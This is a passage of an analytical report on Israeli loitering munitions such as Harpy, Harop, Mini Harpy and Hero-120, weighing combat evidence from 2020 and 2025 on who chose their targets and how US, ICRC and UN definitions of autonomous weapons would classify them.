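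Recognition may also happen outside the munition. In October 2026, UVision showed an eight-canister Hero-120 launcher connected to its CORTEX mission-management system. The Jerusalem Post's *UVision moves beyond loitering munitions with sensor-to-strike network* describes a separate airborne sensor, made by Wayland Autonomy, that watches a wide area and offers "onboard target generation". A target could then appear on the operator's screen before any Hero-120 is launched. According to UVision's general manager, Itzik Huber, one soldier can now strike several targets instead of one. That soldier has less time to examine each proposal, and two out of three proposals were wrong in the invented example above.

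The Estonian company LendurAI makes a similarly named product, Neocortex. Israel National News' *Israel's loitering munition waits to strike, now with a NATO connection* (September 2026) reported that UVision would add it to munitions for an unnamed NATO country. The companies promise better navigation, better odds of surviving the mission and "more advanced assistance" for operators. They have not disclosed which munition will get the software, so it may not be Hero-120.

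Hero-120 has the strongest sales record of the three. The US Army awarded a five-year, $982 million contract for it in September 2025 without a competition, according to Defense Daily's *Mistral, UVision Nab $982 Million Army Deal To Deliver HERO 120*. Singsit (2026), in *US Army's LUS programme advances as HERO 120 clears test*, reported the first lot acceptance tests in August 2026. Such tests check whether a production batch meets the buyer's specification. But the recognition software is optional, so neither the contract nor the tests show that the Army bought it.

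### Orbiter 1K: a tracker and a motion detector

Aeronautics' *Loitering Munition UAS* (2023), the brochure for Orbiter 1K, lists the target types as "soft-shell vehicles; human". It advertises "advanced autonomous flight modes" and "advanced guidance capabilities", but no target recognition.

Other accounts describe the weapon as more autonomous. In 2017, SIPRI listed Orbiter 1K and Harop among four munitions that could attack autonomously, and it tied that mode in both to an anti-radar seeker. But Aeronautics' brochure for Orbiter 1K lists only a camera, and a weapon for use against people and unarmoured vehicles is an odd choice for attacking radars. SIPRI may have meant another version, but its claim does not fit the one in the brochure.

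Watts and Bode cite press reports of a "shoot and forget" mode. According to these reports, the ground operator can recall the aircraft if it does not find its "planned target", which suggests that a person chose something before launch. Watts and Bode also cite a description of an operator watching the video throughout the mission. Both accounts can be true if "shoot and forget" means that the munition finishes the attack alone after a person picks the target.

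According to the catalogue, the Israeli government suspended Aeronautics' export licence in 2017 after allegations that company executives had attacked an Armenian army position with an Orbiter 1K while demonstrating it to Azerbaijan. The munition reportedly missed its intended target and injured two Armenians. Aeronautics denied carrying out demonstrations on live targets. If the allegation is true, people chose the target, so the episode is not evidence of autonomous target selection.

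Aeronautics' web page for Orbiter 1K now presents a newer munition, Orbiter 2 LM, unveiled in June 2024 (Shephard, *Aeronautics unveils Orbiter 2 loitering munition variant*, 2024). The page, *ORBITER® 2 LM*, lists an "Automatic Video Tracker" and "Video Motion Detection". The tracker holds a lock on a target. Motion detection is a basic form of highlighting that marks whatever moves without classifying it. AeroVironment's *Kestrel MTI Capabilities* (2017) describes a comparable American product that automatically detects people moving on foot. Such software would not distinguish a soldier from a farmer, or possibly from an animal, and would miss a parked lorry.

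This limitation is especially important for Orbiter 1K because it targets people. According to SIPRI, the only weapons that used recognition software to detect people in 2017 were robotic sentry guns, and they could not distinguish soldiers from civilians. Aeronautics does not claim in either of its descriptions that its software can make this distinction.

### What has changed since 2023

In 2023, Bode and Watts published a study of 24 loitering munitions, including SkyStriker, Hero-120, Orbiter 1K and several other Israeli weapons. Using brochures, press reports and other open sources, they found references to AI in only two of the 24, Russia's Lancet-3 and Turkey's Kargu-2.

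The count covered only public references, so an Israeli maker could have had such software without disclosing it. The result also depends on what counts as AI. The same catalogue cites analysts who say that the American Switchblade 600 has automatic target recognition, yet Bode and Watts do not count it among the two. Software can recognise targets by comparing shapes with stored templates, as it did in the 1970s, without anyone calling it AI.

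A new count would have to add Hero-120, because UVision has advertised AI-driven recognition for its launcher since October 2024 and an AI tracker for the munition since at least October 2025. It would probably also add SkyStriker, based on Zona Militar's report, although Elbit America's own datasheet lists only "aided" recognition and describes a proposal. Orbiter 1K's classification would not change.

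## What combat use shows about who chose the targets

Combat should show how much of a munition's advertised capability an army uses. The best-documented cases are Azerbaijan's war with Armenia in 2020 and the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Most reports from both conflicts are about what the munitions hit and how many the defenders shot down.

According to Bode and Watts, the first combat use of any loitering munition was probably in April 2016, when an Azerbaijani Harop reportedly hit a bus and killed seven Armenian military volunteers.

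### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

Azerbaijan and Armenia fought over the region of Nagorno-Karabakh from 27 September to 10 November 2020. SIPRI estimates that Azerbaijan had about 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers, all of which use cameras. Azerbaijan seems to have used loitering munitions first against Armenian radars and missile launchers, and later against artillery, armour, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas.

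The clearest Harop strike is from October 2020. Video posted online appears to show the munition destroying a 36D6 radar, known in NATO as Tin Shield, from an Armenian S-300 air-defence system. Analysts suspect that Harops hit other S-300 equipment.

The other losses are much harder to attribute to a particular weapon. Open-source analysts have listed wrecked tanks, rocket launchers, radars and trucks, but Bode and Watts point out that this work does not identify the type of loitering munition behind each strike, so any of Azerbaijan's types could have been responsible. If SIPRI's estimate is right, Harop can account for at most 50 hits, and fewer if some missed.

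The kinds of target still give some evidence of how they were chosen. A parked gun or a supply truck does not transmit like a radar, so a radar seeker could not have found it. Either a person or software found it in a camera picture, or planners entered its coordinates beforehand. Aviram writes that a camera seeker needs a person until it has locked on, and IAI has not described software that lets Harop recognise targets by itself. So if the weapon was a Harop, an operator probably chose the target. But this conclusion comes mainly from the weapon's design, and would have been much the same before the war.

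### Biplanes as bait

One account of the war describes Harop finding its own targets. Azerbaijan reportedly converted old Antonov An-2 biplanes to fly by remote control and sent them towards Armenia's air defences. Joël Postma, whom Bode and Watts quote, writes that when the Armenian systems tracked and engaged the biplanes, Harop "picked up the radar signal" and dived on the target.

If that is literally true, the munition selected the radar, as Harpy does. But the Harop that IAI sells almost certainly has no radar seeker, so something else probably picked up the signal. Azerbaijan could have located the radar from another aircraft or a ground station and passed the position to a Harop operator, who found it with the camera. Either way, an observer would see a biplane arrive, a radar switch on and a munition destroy the radar.

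Postma's examples of the systems that fired at the decoys include the short-range SA-13. Its missiles home on heat and it uses radar mainly to measure distance, so it would have given a radar-homing munition relatively little to follow. But an operator with a camera could have looked for the vehicle once it fired.

The timing of a radar's shutdown could distinguish the two versions. If an Armenian crew switched off its radar a minute before impact and the Harop still hit the antenna, a camera must have been guiding it by then. A hit on a radar that transmitted until impact would fit both versions. Bode and Watts suggest that Harop may be technically able to attack without human assessment, but that armies currently operate it with a human in the loop.

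### What a strike video proves

Harop destroys itself when it attacks, so any footage from its camera must have reached the ground by radio before impact. A clip that runs until the last moment proves that the data link carried video throughout the dive.

Video received from a munition does not prove that the operator could still send it commands. During an attack, the munition's receiver is close to the enemy's jammers, while the operator's receiver may be 100 kilometres away. Jamming near the target could therefore block an order to abort without interrupting the video.

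A box around the target in the footage probably means a tracker was following it, but the box would look the same whether an operator or software had placed it. A clip that begins with the dive also leaves out the earlier choice of target. A longer recording would be more useful because it might show the camera moving from one vehicle to another, stopping, zooming in and returning to the first. That would look very much like a person deciding, although a programmed search could produce some of the same movements.

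Videos filmed from the ground or from another drone are even weaker evidence, because they do not show that the munition's own camera was working.

Azerbaijan's government also chose which clips to release. Its Defence Ministry posted footage on its website every day, and the government showed it on big screens in Baku. A government that wants to advertise its successes has little reason to publish an aborted dive or a hit on the wrong vehicle, so the released videos don't show how often operators aborted attacks.

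At least some operators could probably watch their attacks, because Azerbaijan would have had no footage from its munitions to show if it had used only ones that attacked without a camera or a link. Operators would have needed that view to choose targets by camera, but the footage doesn't show that they chose them.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India carried out air strikes on Pakistan in the early hours of 7 May 2025, after an attack on tourists in Kashmir the month before. It targeted Pakistani air defences on the morning of 8 May. Outlook Business' *India Neutralises Pak's Drone Barrage* (2025) quotes the Indian Defence Ministry as saying that its forces had targeted radars and other systems at several locations, and that it had "reliably learnt" that one at Lahore had been put out of action.

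The Indian government's Press Information Bureau gave more detail six days later. Its *Operation SINDOOR* (2025) credits loitering munitions with "each finding and destroying high-value targets", including radars and missile systems. It does not name Harpy or Harop. The only Israeli-designed munition it mentions is SkyStriker, which the Indian company Alpha Design builds with Elbit. SkyStriker appears in a list of Indian drone businesses, with no claim that anyone fired it at Pakistan.

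Indian and Pakistani accounts differ on which IAI weapon India used. *India's Harpy Drones target enemy radar systems in Pakistan* (Nautiyal, 2025), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, says that Indian forces used Harpy against air defences. Pakistan's military says that it shot down Harops. Dawn's *25 Israeli-made drones used by India in attempt to attack Pakistan* reports both claims. Both could be true, since Watts and Bode list India as a user of both weapons, but the similar names would also be easy to confuse.

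Pakistan's count of downed drones rose quickly. Asia News Network's *25 Israeli-made drones used by India in attempt to attack Pakistan* gives an early figure of 12 downed, plus one that got through and hit a military target. The military then claimed 25 Harops, and The Express Tribune's *Pakistan downs 29 Israeli-made Harop drones used by India* (2025) reports 29, brought down with electronic countermeasures and conventional weapons. PIB, however, says that India carried out all its strikes "without loss of Indian assets". This may be because India does not count munitions it never expected to get back as lost assets.

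India and Pakistan also disagree about the damage. India says it neutralised the air-defence system at Lahore. According to Overt Defense's *Pakistan Claims Shootdowns Of 25 Indian Drones* (2025), the Pakistani military acknowledged that a Harop had injured four soldiers and partly damaged a military facility near the city. Both may be describing the same strike, since destroying one antenna would only partly damage a base but might leave its missiles without radar guidance.

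Pakistan also said that a Harop had killed one civilian and injured another at Miano. Even if that is accurate, it does not show what the target was or whether anyone chose to strike that place. An operator might have mistaken something there for a target, the tracker might have slipped off the intended target, or a Harop that Pakistani forces had jammed or shot might have fallen there.

### Does anyone say how India chose the targets?

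PIB's phrase "each finding and destroying" comes closest to describing munitions that chose their own targets, because read literally it means that the munitions found them. But PIB also describes loitering munitions in general as circling an area "searching for a suitable target", and the phrase may simply echo that definition. Like IAI's sentence about Harop locating and identifying targets, it also leaves out whoever was watching the screen.

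The ANI report describes Harpy's capability, saying it "can autonomously seek and strike" targets that transmit. The Express Tribune calls the Harops "remotely-piloted aircraft", which suggests that an operator controls them, but newspapers use that phrase for almost any military drone. Neither report explains how the radar at Lahore was selected.

If ANI is right that a Harpy destroyed the radar, then, as with any Harpy mission, how far people chose the target depends on whether the planners already knew where it was. India may well have known. PIB quotes the head of India's space agency as saying that at least ten satellites work round the clock for the country's security, although it does not connect them to this attack. The destroyed radar would look the same whether or not the planners knew its location, and would also look the same if a Harop operator had picked it out on camera.

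The places where Pakistan reported shooting down drones raise a different question about control. The Express Tribune's *Drones sent by India and downed by Pakistan were Israeli-made Harop* (2025) lists ten, including Lahore, Karachi and Mianwali. Mianwali is roughly 250 kilometres from the nearest Indian-held territory, while Harop's data link reaches about 200. With the same approximation for the radio horizon as before, a munition 250 kilometres from its control station has to stay above

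(250 ÷ 4.12)² ≈ 3,680 metres

for a direct signal to reach it at all. In a vertical dive at 225 knots, it would drop below that height about 32 seconds before impact.

If a Harop reached Mianwali, either India had a relay or a satellite link, or the operator had lost contact. If contact was lost, the munition might have been flying to coordinates, following a programmed route, or off course. Pakistan may also have misidentified the drone. The location is a reason to ask about the communications equipment, but it is not nearly enough to show that a Harop was searching for targets on its own.

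### What wreckage can identify

Pakistan's military said it was collecting debris from across the country. According to The Media Line, the military's spokesman showed pictures of wreckage from several sites during a televised briefing. Overt Defense captions the images the government released as "alleged" Harop wreckage.

Wreckage is good evidence of the model, but Harpy NG has the same airframe as Harop, so a wing or tail might have come from either. An investigator would need the nose, to see whether it held a camera or a radar seeker, or a part with a readable serial number. The older Harpy has a different shape, so its airframe might be enough to identify it.

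The type of seeker partly indicates who chose the target. A munition with only a radar seeker could not have shown an operator a picture, and one with only a camera could not have homed in on a radar signal. Mini Harpy has both, so even a perfectly preserved wreck would not show whether its crew had selected man-in-the-loop or fully autonomous operation. According to ICRC (2021), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, "even just a change of doctrine" could let many remote-controlled weapons attack without approval. Investigators could not detect such a change from the debris.

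Memory chips from captured munitions might hold more evidence. Three SkyStrikers crashed and were captured in the 2020 war, according to a count by the open-source group Oryx that Bode and Watts cite. If their memory survived and was not encrypted, a laboratory could perhaps recover the settings or even a record of the last commands.

### The 98 percent success rate

In its sponsored article in Naval News, IAI claims that "hundreds" of Harops have been used in combat, in harsh conditions and against electronic countermeasures, "delivering 98% of mission success". The article does not name the wars or define success.

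The number of munitions is already hard to place. Azerbaijan had only about 50 Harops by SIPRI's estimate, so "hundreds" must include other users' launches, unless the estimate is much too low. The article is undated, and it is unclear whether the figure covers May 2025. If it does, it clashes badly with Pakistan's claims. Counting each of the 29 reported shootdowns as a failure, a failure rate of 2% would imply

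29 ÷ 0.02 = 1,450 launches,

which is not believable for a few days of fighting. Pakistan's early figures, 12 drones down and one that got through, would give a success rate of about 8%. Each side has an obvious interest in its own number.

Even a carefully audited success rate would not show whether operators or software chose the targets. If 98 of 100 munitions hit what they dived on, either could have chosen all 98 targets. The rate also would not show whether the targets were the right ones. If an operator calls off an attack because children are nearby, and the munition later runs out of fuel, that could count as a failure, in which case more careful operators would lower the rate.

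IAI also writes that Harop works on the principle of "shoot first and then seek a target". This could describe an operator searching with the camera after launch or a munition searching alone. The success rate does not distinguish between the two.

### What the researchers could not establish

Watts and Bode ask readers to treat the entries in their catalogue of 24 loitering munitions as indicative, because the public information has gaps and they have neither used the weapons nor watched anyone test them. They add that the sources are vague and sometimes contradictory because people disagree about what "autonomy" means, and that the rules of engagement under which armies operate these weapons are largely unknown. A munition may have "latent" autonomous features, but Watts and Bode say they cannot claim to know whether anyone has fielded them.

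In a June 2023 article on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, Bode and Watts wrote that loitering munitions "appear not to be currently used" as autonomous weapons, because most manufacturers describe a human operator who has to authorise each attack. This is evidence about design and marketing rather than combat use, and the article also warns that much of the available information comes from sources close to the makers. It is reasonable to guess that operators authorised attacks by camera-guided munitions, but the argument does not apply to Harpy, whose maker says it needs no operator.

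In a footnote to their main study, Bode and Watts write that it remains unclear whether weapons such as Harpy "have been fielded in an autonomous mode", and cite a 2021 paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross. But that paper lists "loitering weapons with autonomous modes used against radars and possibly vehicles" among autonomous weapons already in use, so the uncertainty is better credited to Bode and Watts than to the Red Cross.

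The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) repeats that some loitering munitions already in use either match its definition of an autonomous weapon or "have modes that function in this manner". An army can use a weapon of the second kind without ever switching on its autonomous mode, so its use alone does not show who chose the target. The ICRC cites the report of an expert meeting, an academic briefing and a database of weapons. The statement does not name a model or a battle, so it does not settle what happened at Lahore or in Nagorno-Karabakh.

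An official report may leave it unclear who chose the targets, as a case from Libya shows. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts appeared to say that forces linked to the Libyan government had used the Turkish Kargu-2 munition to attack militias without human supervision. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out every mission in full. Yet STM had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". This contradiction makes the denial less convincing, but it does not show which mode the crews in Libya used. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn, cited by Bode and Watts, considers this kind of claim extremely difficult to verify.

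### Records that would settle a case

Armies and manufacturers could answer most of these questions from records they may already keep.

| Record | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Mission log with exact times | Whether an operator's command or a match in the seeker started the dive | What the operator saw and understood |
| Recording of the operator's screen and voice | How the target was found, how long the operator looked and whether software had marked it first | Whether other crews worked in the same way |
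| Rules of engagement | Which modes commanders allowed and who had to approve an attack | Whether the crew followed the rules |
| Software settings loaded for the flight | The search area, emitter library, attack mode and response to a lost data link | Which of these functions came into play |

The log is the most valuable evidence. If a Harop's log records an operator marking a vehicle at 14:02:10 and ordering an attack at 14:02:31, a person chose that target and had at least 21 seconds to reconsider. If a Mini Harpy's log records a match with a stored radar signature at 14:02:10, the start of a dive at 14:02:11 and no command in between, the munition selected the radar. A log in which software proposes a target and the operator approves it half a second later would be harder to interpret. The operator formally made the decision, but judging whether they had looked at the target at all would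 require the screen recording.

For Harpy, the log would almost always show that the seeker started the attack. Investigators would also need the mission plan to see whether the crew already knew the radar's position.

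## Whether the three IAI weapons count as autonomous weapons

Whether a munition counts as an "autonomous weapon" depends on the definition, even when a complete mission log shows who chose the target. The US military's definition matters to IAI because Palladyne AI hopes to sell all three munitions to American forces. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses its own definition to argue for new law. Governments have negotiated another at United Nations talks in Geneva, and future international rules may start from it.

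### The three definitions

Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it "can select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a law paper that uses Harpy as one of its two main examples, quotes the current wording. The department issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

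The ICRC's 2026 definition covers weapons that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention".

The UN definition comes from a group of government experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their June 2026 draft covers weapons, together with any connected components, that can "identify, select, and engage a target" and do so "without intervention by a human operating the system". A weapon still counts if people determined only a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if the people planning or carrying out the attack determined "the specific target or group of targets".

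The group revised this draft at its last session and adopted its final report in the early hours of 5 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed. Shortly before the adoption, the chair read out the group's understanding of the definition, and a machine-generated United Nations transcript records the statement.

None of the three definitions depends on how advanced the software is, so a munition with a simple radar receiver can qualify as autonomous when one with excellent image recognition does not.

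### The American line between autonomous and semi-autonomous

Under the US directive, a semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service places some fire-and-forget missiles in this category because a person has selected their targets.

The directive also describes human-supervised autonomous weapons, which an operator can monitor and halt, so the power to stop an attack does not make a weapon semi-autonomous. For a weapon to be semi-autonomous, a person must have selected the target.

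A US Senate bill published on govinfo expressly includes, in its definition of semi-autonomous weapons, those that find, track and identify potential targets and alert operators to them. Mini Harpy fits this description because its radar seeker turns the camera towards a signal and an operator then decides whether to attack.

US policy allows autonomous weapons, but senior Pentagon officials must approve systems covered by the directive's review before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. An American Harpy would presumably have to pass that review.

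### How each weapon comes out

Harpy is an autonomous weapon under all three definitions when its crew sends it to look for radars in unknown positions. Assuming IAI's description is complete, Harop falls outside all three because it cannot attack until an operator selects the target after launch. Specialists sometimes group the two together anyway. Sari, for example, lists both in a footnote as similar to Phalanx, a ship's gun that detects and shoots at incoming missiles by itself.

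Mini Harpy has to be classified mode by mode. The table assumes a munition with the fully autonomous option installed.

| Weapon and use | US directive | ICRC | UN text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, radar positions unknown | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Harpy, sent against one known radar | Unclear: it can select, but the crew intends it to hit only that radar | Probably not autonomous | Unclear: it can select, but people determined the target |
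| Harop | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Mini Harpy, radar homing without approval | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Mini Harpy, radar homing under supervision | Autonomous, human-supervised | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Mini Harpy, radar cue and visual approval | Semi-autonomous, unless the unused mode counts | Not autonomous in this mode | Unclear: the unused mode counts, but the operator determines the target |
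| Mini Harpy, camera search by an operator | Semi-autonomous, unless the unused mode counts | Not autonomous in this mode | Unclear, for the same reason |

If the Mini Harpy can also use its camera autonomously, one that found and attacked a tank without approval would be autonomous under all three definitions.

### Does an unused capability count?

An army could buy the Mini Harpy with the autonomous option but use it only with a man in the loop. The munition would then fit the American definition of an autonomous weapon, because it "can" select targets, and also the definition of a semi-autonomous one, because the army intends it to attack only targets that operators have picked. The ICRC's definition is easier to apply to a single attack because it doesn't include the word "can".

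The UN chair said, "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. An army could not exclude Mini Harpy from the definition just by promising to leave its autonomous mode off.

However, the exception in the UN text depends on what people do in a particular attack. An operator who picks out a truck on the screen has determined the specific target. Mini Harpy then falls under the exception, even though its capability meets the definition. The chair wanted the provisions read together, but did not address a weapon that can switch between modes. The most sensible reading is probably that the weapon itself counts, so states must test and review it as an autonomous weapon, but limits on autonomous attacks apply only when it makes one. A government could instead argue that the exception excludes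 its Mini Harpys altogether.

Under a capability test, a weapon's classification can also depend on software that nobody outside the company has seen. If IAI had built into Harop an unannounced ability to find and attack vehicles on its own, Harop would meet the UN definition even if no customer had ever switched that ability on. A Mini Harpy sold without the autonomous option would be classified the same way as an ordinary Harop, though it might look identical to a Mini Harpy with the option.

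Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can also change without any change to its hardware. Sari describes the Israeli company Rafael's SPICE-250, a guided bomb with target recognition. The operator normally assigns each bomb a target. Rafael lets customers set their own policy on whether a bomb that cannot find its target may attack something else.

### Small changes in wording

A UN draft of November 2024 covered weapons that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. Under that wording, Mini Harpy might have counted as an autonomous weapon even when an operator approves each attack, because the seeker identifies the radar and the munition carries out the dive. The June 2026 text requires the weapon to identify, select and engage the target, so the operator's selection puts that attack outside the definition, if the weapon's unused mode is disregarded.

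Supporters of "and/or" wanted to close a loophole. If a person who approves every machine proposal without looking counts as selecting the target, a manufacturer could avoid the definition by adding an approval button. Critics have made the same complaint about nominal operator control, but here the nominal control would decide which rules apply. Opponents worried that a broad definition would cover homing missiles that armies already use lawfully.

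The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the final session, records Ireland's warning that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer a weapon operates. The chair then proposed another change, adding "and the moment of engagement" to the exception. If this meant that people had to determine both the target and the time, Harpy would count as an autonomous weapon even when its crew sent it against a known radar, because the enemy would determine the time by switching the radar on.

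Harpy attacks equipment, but this does not exclude it from the UN text's definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, specifies that a weapon used only to damage or destroy objects can still fall within the definition. Harpy's warhead can also kill a radar crew.

### Did the planners already choose Harpy's target?

Those who call Harpy an autonomous weapon focus on the individual radar it attacks. The laws of war require people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. Sari argues that this duty applies to the particular object. Knowing that rocket launchers are military equipment does not establish whether the object in front of a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. People also cannot weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain without knowing which object the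 weapon will hit and what is near it.

On this view, Harpy's planners approve only a description of the target, and the munition finds and attacks an object that fits it. Sari considers this genuine target selection, although the paper puts Harpy at the "conservative end of the automation range" because so much is fixed before launch.

The opposing view is that people have already made every choice that involves judgement. They set the area, the search time, the priorities and the emitter library, and Harpy cannot add a new kind of target. Britain made a similar argument in 2018, saying that systems such as Phalanx can detect targets within parameters that a controller sets but cannot both detect and select them through their own reasoning.

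Sari's analysis partly supports this side. Harpy recognises a radar by the same emission that defines the target class, so each match is a direct application of the planners' legal judgement about that class.

The argument is strongest when the planners know what is in the area. Suppose they know that a valley contains six hostile radars, have checked the surroundings of each, and launch six Harpys to destroy them all. It hardly matters which munition hits which radar. The planners have chosen the six targets about as clearly as a pilot who attacks a group of aircraft.

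Now suppose two identical batteries are in positions unknown to the planners, one in an empty field and the other beside a hospital. After launching a single Harpy, the planners cannot say which battery it will hit. It may be the one whose crew transmits first. The planners' instructions are the same in either case, so those instructions do not determine whether the warhead explodes beside the hospital.

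If setting the criteria always counted as choosing the target, it would be hard to call any weapon autonomous, because people would write the criteria even for a drone that hunted anyone carrying a rifle. A radar signature is far more precise than "anyone carrying a rifle", which is a good reason to trust Harpy more, but Harpy still picks the individual target.

The case for calling Harpy autonomous also has a weak point. As Sari notes, to "select" normally means to choose between alternatives. A Harpy that detects one matching radar and dives on it has not compared it with another target. It has, however, rejected every signal that did not match, perhaps including those from a ship's navigation radar or an airport radar. That seems enough to count as selection, though a much more limited kind than a commander's choice between two bridges.

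The UN chair's statement supports the same conclusion. A "specific group of targets" must be one that the people responsible for the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the system still counts as an autonomous weapon. "Enemy radars in this area" is such a class.

Some governments had wanted the text to make this clearer. Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets" because it feared that "specific group of targets" could allow a weapon to pick individual objects within a broader category. The chair kept "specific group of targets" and recorded an understanding that largely meets the concern, though an oral explanation may carry less weight than the text.

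Harpy is therefore an autonomous weapon on the mission IAI advertises. The argument that people chose the targets in advance is stronger as a defence of using such a weapon than as a reason to deny that it is autonomous. People remain responsible for the search area, the target library and the decision to launch, and careful planners can make an unlawful strike much less likely.

### Israel and the decision of November 2026

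Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists Israel among the speakers at the UN discussions on 12 May 2025, but the list does not show what Israel argued. IAI's description of Harpy as "fully autonomous" does not establish the government's position either, even though the state owns the company.

The expert group adopted its September report by consensus, so Israel, as a party to the convention, did not block it. That is weak evidence of support, since Turkey also joined the consensus while putting on record that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

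By then 76 states, 70 of them parties to the convention, supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch also reported that Russia and the United States had weakened the final report, which lost its references to predictability and reliability.

On 21 November 2026, the convention's review conference agreed to begin developing international rules. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that most states favoured a legally binding agreement, while the United States, Russia and other countries that have the technology were reluctant. American and Russian opposition kept the conference from mandating treaty negotiations, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Experts now have two years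 to draft a text, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

The definition could still change. The December draft left room for excluding certain types of systems later, so a government that owns Harpys could ask to exempt anti-radar weapons.

### What limits on targets, area and time would do

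The December draft called on states to limit the number, duration and geographical scope of a weapon's autonomous attacks, as well as the types of targets. The draft is not yet binding, but it gives an idea of what the new rules might require.

Limits on target types would affect Harpy least. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature" and gives military radars as an example. Planners could keep missile-guidance radars in Harpy's target library. They would probably have to remove a civilian air-traffic radar that the enemy was using to track aircraft, since it would be a military objective only because of that use, which could end before Harpy arrived.

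An area limit would need careful drafting. Harpy already flies to a preset patrol area, but its seeker can detect radars outside that area, and a radar's signal reveals its direction but not its distance. Harpy dives almost vertically, so it must be nearly above a radar before it attacks. Software could therefore compare the munition's position with the boundary just before the dive and cancel any attack outside it.

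With a time limit, a great deal would depend on when the clock started. Take a limit of two hours and a patrol area 200 kilometres away. As before, Harpy needs 100 minutes to get there and could normally search for another 440. If the clock starts at launch, each munition can search for only 20 minutes, and covering the same period would take

440 ÷ 20 = 22 munitions.

If the two-hour limit starts on arrival, four would be enough. The stricter version, which starts at launch, would make long patrols very expensive or lead crews to launch from closer to the enemy. It would also ensure that no Harpy attacked on instructions more than two hours old.

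A cap on the number of attacks per munition would not restrict the Harpy, because each one can attack only once. The cap would have to cover the whole operation, since one of the older batteries can launch 54 Harpies.

Under the December draft, people should also be able to deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" the weapon should have a self-destruct or similar mechanism. Harpy's preset self-destruction would satisfy this. If negotiators changed "and/or" to "and", Harpy would also need a data link.

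A two-hour limit would barely affect Mini Harpy, because its battery runs out by then. Limits on target types would matter more if its autonomy extends to targets found by its camera. The ICRC's proposal would allow it to attack tanks, which are military by nature, but not ordinary lorries carrying ammunition.

These limits would not apply to Harop as long as an operator selected every target. If an army set it to look for new targets after losing the data link, they would all apply.
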